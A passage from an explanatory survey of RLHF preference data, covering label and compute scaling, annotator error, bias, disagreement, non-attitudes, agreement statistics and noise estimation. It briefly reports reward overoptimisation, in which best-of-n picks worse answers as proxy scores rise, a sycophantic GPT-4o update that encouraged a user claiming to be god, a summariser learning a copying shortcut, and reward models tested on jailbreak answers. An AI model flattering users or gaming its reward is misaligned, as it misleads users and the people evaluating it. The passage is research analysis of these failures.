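If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, for example, the best of n random answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows with √(ln n), because exceptional answers are rare. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect reading of the labels can't identify an answer better than the best of those. The experiments fit this pattern closely, though with the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fit almost as well. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human annotators.

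*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) mostly measured the effects of training prompts and model size, although it is another paper researchers cite as evidence that labels bring diminishing returns. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models with 9 billion, 32 billion or about 200 billion parameters. When the policy trained on more than 200,000 prompts, its results on reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off, while its reward kept rising. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4% on average but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9%.

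Using more compute per prompt didn't help much either. Across five benchmarks, the smallest policy averaged 50.7 before RLHF. Training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised that to 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the scores were 53.5 and 53.6. On a separate test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences.

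In all these comparisons, Hou and colleagues added prompts, sampled answers or parameters, not preference labels. When they expanded the reward model's training data on mathematics problems, its choices kept improving, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. Those labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to preferences. Still, the study gives stronger evidence of diminishing returns for compute than for labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns prompts. It reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance noticeably worse, which suggests that good prompts are scarce.

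The algorithm might also explain the weak returns. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match the results of offline RLHF on 200,000, by updating continuously and choosing informative pairs. This is consistent with the curve from Aouad and colleagues, whose proof covers any way of using the labels but assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, which isn't true of online methods. The limit on what a model can learn from labels therefore depends on how developers collect them, and nobody has yet shown where it lies for human annotators and the best available methods.

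### Limits on compute

Compute also takes time to expand. A developer that is already using all its chips must wait for new ones, and for data centres with enough power and a grid connection to run them. Smaller groups wait for shared machines. Each run in the replication by Chandna and colleagues needed about eight GPUs for three days, and the team generally waited several days for its turn.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI increased post-training for GPT-5 as far as it could in the time available. Going further would have required more experiments and more high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. Some of the delay in using more compute therefore comes from the time people need to do this work.

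Compute can also make answers worse. In one method that Gao and colleagues tested, best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score of the chosen answers followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

This rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. Beyond that point, drawing more samples produces worse answers, even though the small reward model's scores keep rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models reduced the damage, so spending compute on them can help, but more labels also reduced it.

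Even with a perfect reward model, drawing more samples would bring diminishing returns, since the best of n answers improves only as √(ln n). Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of labels. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many labels can then support up to ten times as many samples per prompt.

Errors of this kind have reached a released product. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert uses this to illustrate how optimising too hard for a flawed measure of human approval can work against users' needs.

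### Which premises hold in 2026

There is a shortage of raters who can find subtle mistakes in specialist work and have the time to look for them. The evidence for this shortage is good, even without the disputed claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead. The total number of rater hours is the weakest reason to think human rating scales more slowly than compute, because vendors can supply tens of thousands of people, which is plenty for quick judgments of tone.

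Stale labels still constrain developers that train a policy far from its starting point, because each new round of human judgment takes calendar time. A large workforce is probably difficult to manage, but the difficulty has been poorly measured. Simulations provide good evidence of diminishing returns, but these affect compute too, so they can't by themselves explain why human rating would scale more slowly. A developer can offset diminishing returns on compute by buying ten times as many chips, if that many are available. Buying ten times as many labels works about as well for emails to landlords, but not for code reviews that each take an experienced programmer 50 minutes.

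## Error, bias, disagreement and missing preferences

The flip rate ε makes sense only when a comparison has a correct label, and many comparisons don't have one. The word "noise", which researchers often use for every unexpected label, covers four different things that need different responses.

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot whether their first app is ready to launch. The app stores its users' passwords as plain text. Answer A is blunt and correct: "No. Anyone who breaks in can read every password." An annotator instead picks Answer B, which congratulates the beginner on their progress and suggests reading about security at some point.

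This could be a random error. The annotator may have meant to click on A, or skimmed past the word "passwords". To test for this, the developer can show the same person the same pair a few weeks later and give them time to read it. If the first label was a random error, they will usually pick A.

An annotator's choice of answer B over answer A may reflect systematic bias, a tendency that many annotators share and that the developer doesn't want in the labels. Annotators may, for instance, favor answers that open with praise, as B does, even though their instructions tell them to judge usefulness. Asking again doesn't expose this bias, because the same annotator and most colleagues would still pick B. The developer has to change the suspected feature and hold the rest fixed, for example by adding the same praise to A. If the choices follow the praise, the annotators are biased. Whether the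 tendency counts as bias depends on what the developer asked for, because a company that only wanted to know which answer people enjoy would count it as a preference.

A third possibility is that annotators really disagree. One thinks a beginner who hears a flat "no" will give up, and another thinks the users' passwords matter more. Each would answer the same way next month, and they would still differ after learning that A is correct and agreeing on what the instructions mean. Without that agreement, unclear instructions can be mistaken for real disagreement, as when some annotators read "helpful" as "encouraging" and others read it as "informative".

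Finally, the annotator may have had no preference and answered only because the task required it. Someone who has never written software may not know whether plain-text passwords are a problem, and may not care about the tone. They pick B because it is on the left. Like a random error, a missing preference makes people contradict themselves, but a careful second look doesn't settle their answer. It keeps changing when the developer swaps the order of the responses or rewords the question, and the annotator will probably choose "no preference" if the form allows it.

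### What more labels can average away

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask more annotators and take the majority vote. The table shows how often the majority would pick B if annotators decided independently. The percentages in the second column are invented.

| Why annotators pick B | Share who pick B | Majority picks B, 5 annotators | Majority picks B, 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
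| Random error | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Real disagreement | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Missing preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Systematic bias | 60% | 68% | 98% |

Collecting more labels for each comparison averages out random error. But if a bias leads most annotators to the wrong answer, more labels make the majority vote more likely to be wrong. If 70% of annotators actually prefer response A and 30% prefer B, more labels measure that split more precisely, but a majority vote still discards the 30% as if their preferences were mistakes.

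If annotators with no preference between two answers choose at random, a reward model trained on all their individual labels should score the answers about equally, which is reasonable. A majority vote among an odd number of annotators always produces a winner, even when none of them has a preference. If annotators without a preference all use the same cue, such as choosing the longer answer, their labels introduce a bias.

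### Bias towards confidence, length and comfort

Annotators tend to believe answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully annotated a subset themselves.

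| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in authoritative answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, while the researchers found them about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains part of the real difference in accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect too, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is too wide for that to explain much of it.

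Carelessness doesn't explain it well either. In another of the study's experiments, crowdworkers more than 97% of the time gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different question, and they agreed fairly well with one another about factual errors. A developer relying on attention checks and agreement between annotators would have found little wrong.

Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Longer answers scored higher up to the point where they began to repeat themselves. In the password example, a bias towards confidence would favour A, the correct answer, while a bias towards length might favour B. An annotator who chose A for its confidence would therefore give a correct label, but a reward model that learned to favour confidence would also favour confident answers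 that are wrong.

Some biases might come and go with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading conversations about abuse or self-harm, begin to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They model the effect as

p = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that an unstrained annotator picks the comforting answer, f is the fraction of labels that come from strained annotators, and δ is how much strain raises that chance. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share of labels favoring the comforting answer rises from 50% to 53%, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

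Under the Bradley-Terry model, even three points give the comforting answer an extra reward of about 0.12. In an idealised policy update, this multiplies the odds of the policy writing that answer rather than the other one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Annotators who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and material, may also become strained at the same time, which makes their labels less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if judgments within groups of 200 people have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise, but the three-point shift is present with or without it.

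All these values are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence for the theory yet from people who compare answers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from online platforms. To test the theory, a developer would need to track the same annotators over time, with the prompt mix and instructions held fixed, and check whether their preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing conversations. Developers have the records needed for this test, which outsiders generally lack.

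### Disagreement and hidden context

Annotators often disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been published with only combined verdicts (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024). MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

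The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, sometimes giving several causes for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of each sample, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, respectively. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers ran to 356 and 53 words. Annotators may favour longer answers on average even though many of them want short ones, so length can be both a bias and a matter of taste.

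Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because they inferred the causes from the text and had no repeat judgments to show whether annotators would make the same choice again. Some disagreements may be mistakes, or guesses by annotators with no preference. But in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, which is harder to explain by indifference.

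The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces such failures to hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is not given to the reward model. In the password example, one annotator may imagine a hobbyist sharing an app with friends, while another may imagine a founder about to take on paying customers. The reward model receives the same prompt and two answers in both cases.

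The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But only 20% of the labels favour mentioning it, so a reward model fitted to them learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. More labels from the same users would show the same 80/20 split.

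Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when context is hidden, standard training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. If the hidden influences are independent random shocks of the same kind for every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit, which is why averaging works for random error. But no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels, because a comparison doesn't record how much the person cares.

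They also tested a case in which the hidden context was the annotators' instructions. Anthropic had asked annotators to judge helpfulness for half of a public dataset and harmlessness for the other half, and the combined data doesn't show which instruction each label followed. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, and one trained on the mixture did so 25% of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, and the model was almost as accurate about helpfulness as the ordinary one trained on the mixture (66% against 68%).

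### People who had no view

Methods that account for disagreement among annotators assume that the annotators have views on the question. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that developers should check this assumption first, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and judgment. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers, as if they had no opinion and were just being cooperative.

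Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A constructed preference lies between a missing preference and a real one. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but different wording could change the answer.

They looked for both in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries scored chatbot answers. Many of the conversations concerned values or controversial subjects, and participants had no guidelines about what makes an answer good. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that 100 people each rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were deliberately chosen because they were borderline.

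Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Some annotators gave very different scores to the same or similar items. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

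The overall rates are less reliable than these examples suggest. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of them differed in how harmful they were. By the definitions in their appendix, more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings went in the direction they thought correct. The three pairs they considered equivalent give a cleaner estimate, with 16.7% of ratings differing by more than 30 points. Even in these pairs, the first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average than the second, so part of the difference was a shared response to the wording, which is closer to bias than to a missing preference.

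For PRISM, the appendix reports a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold that gave 19.9% in the main text. The appendix figure covers a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which may include different answers to the same prompt, and people have good reason to score those differently.

PRISM's participants also rated up to four answers side by side on an unnumbered slider. The greeting might have scored 10 next to three better answers and 100 next to three worse ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scale adds some noise to each person's ratings. Such shifts in score can occur without changing which answer wins, so neither rate is an estimate of ε.

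To find the causes of the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts (such as a score of 47 and then 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt) and one as a real but unsettled view.

The sample is small and leaves out everyone who answered consistently, so it can't show how common missing preferences are. The researchers also classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such exchanges. That is sensible for "Hello", but nobody asked the participants whether they had a view, and moving the slider by mistake would produce the same inconsistency.

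The paper's most quoted claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. When the draws came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, 17 of 150 verdicts changed (11%). When they came only from the less consistent half, 11 changed. The 18.6% matches only the two counts combined, 28 of 150, so the effect of removing inconsistent annotators is better stated as 11%.

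The measure of consistency in this simulation is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who gives a mild one 20 and a serious one 80, even though Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. The "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read that gap as evidence that inconsistent judgments tend to be permissive, but it may partly arise because the measure counts people as consistent when they condemn everything on a sensitive theme.

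They didn't retrain a reward model either, so nobody knows whether removing these annotators would improve one. Filtering could also remove annotators who make careful distinctions.

### Whether richer noise models are enough

A defender of current methods could accept most of this and reply that statisticians already have suitable tools. A reward model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and another for each prompt. If some annotators label greetings at random, the model can learn to give those labels almost no weight.

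Ghafouri and colleagues agree that noise models with more parameters are available, but argue that a single model would not distinguish between kinds of response that need different treatment. They say a developer should discard a label from someone with no view, rewrite a question whose wording determines the answer, and preserve a disagreement between people with settled views. They add that standard noise models perform worst when errors lean in one direction.

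The first part of their answer is stronger than the second, which relies on the doubtful measure of consistency. Still, the two sides are closer than they appear, because giving a label no weight is the same as discarding it. A sufficiently detailed model could therefore carry out some of the treatments that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, but it couldn't rewrite a bad question. It would also need data that preference datasets rarely contain, such as repeated items, reworded prompts, answers in swapped order and a "no preference" option.

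Repeating items is the cheapest of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of annotation and reveal annotators who answer at random, but not a shared bias or a question that people read differently. If the password example has only one label, like most of InstructGPT's comparisons, and that label favours the gentle answer, no noise model can show whether the annotator misclicked, was swayed by the praise, wanted to encourage a beginner or didn't know what plain text was.

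## Measuring how often annotators are wrong

Developers seldom know the correct label for a comparison, so they can't simply count mistakes. Gold items help only with questions that have a known answer. Developers usually publish how often two people gave the same label, but converting that figure into an error rate requires assumptions that often fail.

### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and a computer randomly picks which answer appears on the left.

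| | Ben picks left | Ben picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks left | 40 | 15 |
| Ana picks right | 12 | 33 |

They agree on 73 pairs. That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate, and p_e is the rate that Ana and Ben would reach if each picked left and right as often as they do now, but independently of the other. Ana picks the left answer 55% of the time and Ben 52%, so by chance both would pick left in 28.6% of pairs and right in 21.6%. That makes p_e 50.2% and κ = (0.73 − 0.502) / 0.498, or 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

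Kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, copes with missing labels and can handle numerical scores:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Ana and Ben disagree on 27% of pairs, and labels drawn at random would disagree 50% of the time, so alpha is also 0.46. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot responses. Alpha was 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's model o3 and the average of the crowdworkers. The researchers tended to agree with o3 when they read cases where it differed from the crowdworkers.

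Kappa depends on how the developer records the choices. Two annotators who ignore everything except length and independently pick the longer answer 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). If the developer records their choices as left or right, kappa is 0.49, slightly higher than for Ana and Ben. If the developer records them as longer or shorter, kappa is 0 because chance accounts for all the agreement.

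Some annotators also grade how strongly they prefer an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 samples, reports a quadratic-weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so small disagreements lower it only slightly. Suppose two annotators use the grades −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, with negative grades favouring the left answer. They give identical grades when the preference is 2 or 3 in either direction, but pick opposite answers when it is weak (−1 or 1). Their weighted kappa is 0.86, although they choose different answers in a third of the pairs. Real annotators are unlikely to follow this exact pattern, but it shows why a weighted kappa can't replace the plain agreement rate.

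### From agreement to error

Now suppose that every comparison has a correct label, and that each annotator reverses it with probability ε, independently of the other. Two annotators agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or when both are wrong, which has probability ε². The agreement rate p is therefore

p = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and solving for the error rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2p − 1)) / 2

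Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% implies about 25%. Annotators who were wrong 84% or 75% of the time would agree just as often, so developers have to assume that annotators do better than chance.

If the two annotators have different error rates, the relation becomes

2p − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁) × (1 − 2ε₂)

This version is useful for comparing crowdworkers with researchers, who make mistakes too.

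The table shows what happens when the assumptions fail. All four cases are invented.

| Case | Agreement | Error rate from the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every pair | 73% | 16% | 16% |
| Half the pairs are obvious, and annotators guess on the rest | 75% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone falls for a fake link in a fifth of the pairs, and errs 10% of the time on the rest | 86% | 8% | 28% |
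| No errors, but 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B | 58% | 30% | 0% |

The fake link is based on a real problem. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. When annotators share a weakness like this, they agree more often without becoming more accurate.

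Real disagreement has the opposite effect, and clear instructions don't always remove it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under a structured annotation protocol.

Changing the question can also change the agreement rate. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Under the formula, these rates would imply error rates of 26% for the overall question, 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety. Some of the apparent error was probably disagreement about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

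Having the same person repeat a comparison rules out differences between people as a cause of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few comparisons, that gap could be chance. The remaining 32% may include second answers of "about the same", which are not quite reversals. Still, if people often contradict themselves, high agreement between different people is unlikely.

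### Published agreement rates

Early figures came from OpenAI's work on short texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), contractors picked the best of four story continuations or summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators chose between two summaries. The table also includes two datasets with newer models' answers. University students judged helpfulness and harmlessness for *RMB* (2024), and *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 randomly selected samples.

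The "beyond chance" column uses the formula for kappa, but assumes that chance agreement is 50% for two options and 25% for four. The last column assumes independent errors at equal rates, and doesn't apply to a choice among four options.

| Source | Comparison | Agreement | Beyond chance | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations | Labellers with each other | 38% | 0.17 | – |
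| | Author with labeller | 44% | 0.25 | – |
| | Authors with each other | 62% | 0.49 | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Labellers with each other | 46% | 0.28 | – |
| | Author with labeller | 38% | 0.17 | – |
| | Authors with each other | 61% | 0.48 | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| | Labeller with researcher | 77% | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
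| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| | Held-out labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researcher with crowdworker | about 63% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| | Students, harmlessness | 86% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| *TaP* | Human annotators with each other | nearly 80% | 0.60 | 0.11 |

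The main text of the 2019 paper lists 38% and 46% as agreement rates between authors and contractors, but its appendix, which has the full breakdown, lists them as rates between pairs of contractors. The table uses the appendix's version.

On summaries, the contractors agreed with each other more often than with Ziegler and colleagues, by eight percentage points, give or take about five. A shared shortcut might explain the gap. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors checked whether a summary copied its source, because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, as this shortcut would encourage.

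Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room, gave feedback and kept only trainees who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers then agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The 77% in the table comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model, and the estimate for the whole training set is 73%. Because the researchers selected and trained the labellers to agree with them, the figure measures how well the labellers applied OpenAI's standard, not whether other readers would share it.

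Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the strongest labellers on the easiest. Because of this variation, the formula will tend to understate the average error, as it does in the hypothetical example where half the pairs are obvious.

Errors in the same study appear to have been largely independent. If every labeller and researcher erred independently 17% of the time, a majority vote of three labellers would be wrong about 7.5% of the time, and its agreement with a researcher would be 78%, compared with 72% for a single labeller. On the comparisons with enough labels to test this, agreement rose from 72% to 77%. It would not have risen at all if the labellers had all made the same errors. Collecting more labels per comparison would therefore have removed a good part of the error, but OpenAI usually collected only one so that it could cover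 more comparisons.

Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The discussion may have revealed something one of them had missed, or one may have persuaded the other. Either way, their labels weren't independent, so the formula doesn't apply.

The held-out labellers for InstructGPT hadn't taken the screening test, but they agreed with each other more often than the screened labellers who produced the training data did. They may have judged easier comparisons or had more habits in common. Agreement within a group is a poor test of whether screening worked.

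A reward model's accuracy gives another upper limit on random error. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers in their training set 72.4% of the time. No model can predict a random slip, so at most 27.6% of those labels can be random errors. This limit doesn't cover shared biases, which a reward model can learn to predict.

Anthropic's 63% is harder to interpret. The crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time if the researchers were always right, but only about 25% of the time if both groups erred equally often. The figure comes from only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. On these examples, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers'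 labels. That could happen if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random errors.

High agreement between models needs similar caution because models, like people, can share biases. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did.

### Estimating each annotator's error rate

An average error rate doesn't show which annotators to trust. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the correct labels. It guesses the correct labels, uses that guess to estimate each annotator's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps.

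Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Ana alone disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben alone on 10 and Cal alone on 25. In this simplified version, each annotator has a single error rate, and the left and right answers are equally likely to be correct.

1. Treat the majority vote as correct. Ana then has an error rate of 5%, Ben 10% and Cal 25%.
2. Use these rates to work out how likely each majority is to be right. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Cal, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.05/0.95) × (0.90/0.10) × (0.75/0.25), or about 1.4 to 1. That is a probability of 59%.
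3. Estimate the error rates again, with each possible correct label counted in proportion to its probability. Ana's rate falls to 4.8%, while Ben's rises to 11.2% and Cal's to 28.1%.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. The final rates are 1.7% for Ana, 13.8% for Ben and 29.3% for Cal.

| Who disagrees | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first pass | Final estimate |
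|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ana | 5 | 59% | 21% |
| Ben | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| Cal | 25 | 98% | 99% |

Ana's answer now counts for more than Ben's and Cal's combined, because Ben and Cal each agree with Ana more often than with each other. The full method gives every annotator a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. This matters for questions like "Is this answer harmful?", where an annotator may miss harmful answers but rarely object to harmless ones.

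The method still assumes that annotators err independently. Suppose Ana is always right, but Ben and Cal both fall for fake links. Of 100 pairs, all three agree on 70, Ana alone disagrees on 20, and Ben and Cal each disagree alone on 5. Ben and Cal are each wrong on 25 pairs, yet the method estimates their error rates at about 5% and Ana's at 22%. Trusting Ben and Cal more would then strengthen their shared bias. A person with unusual but settled tastes would also look unreliable.

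The method needs several labels on at least some comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of their questions, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. A developer could estimate error rates from such a sample and apply them to the remaining labels if the sample is about as difficult as the rest.

### Labels that a model finds suspicious

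Most public datasets have only one label per comparison, so some researchers use a model to look for errors instead. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the software tool Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a model that wasn't trained on that label predicts a different one with high confidence.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
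|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. SHP consists of Reddit replies, and upvotes determine which of two replies counts as preferred. Pan and colleagues call the shares of flagged samples estimated noise ratios, but they describe those samples as only "potentially" noisy and don't report asking anyone to check them.

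The flags for HH-RLHF and SHP are especially doubtful evidence of error. Pan and colleagues built reward models that score one answer at a time, but these two datasets record which of two answers was preferred. Anthropic's paper describes about 162,000 comparisons, so the 321,600 samples probably come from splitting each comparison into its chosen and rejected answers.

A correct preference label can look wrong after this conversion. If a chatbot writes two bad answers, the better one wins, but a model that sees only that answer may confidently predict that it lost. Suppose the two answers in each pair are random draws from the same distribution of quality, and annotators always choose the better one. Both answers are below the median in a quarter of pairs and above it in another quarter. A model that judged quality perfectly, and predicted that answers above the median won and the rest lost,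 would contradict one of the two labels in each of these pairs. It would therefore contradict 25% of all labels, even though every label was correct.

The mixed instructions behind HH-RLHF could lead Cleanlab to flag more labels, because annotators might prefer a refusal in one conversation and reject it in a similar one judged by the other instruction. Cleanlab can also miss real errors. If most annotators prefer answers with fake links, a model trained on their labels will learn to predict that preference, and Cleanlab may flag the few labels that are correct.

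Better quality control may explain part of HelpSteer's low figure. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States worked from detailed guidelines, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. HelpSteer's annotators also rated answers individually, which suits a model that scores one answer at a time. PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback have individual ratings too, and Cleanlab flagged few of their labels. The gap between 3.58% and 38.97% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's annotators made eleven times as many mistakes.

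### Labels that contradict a known reward

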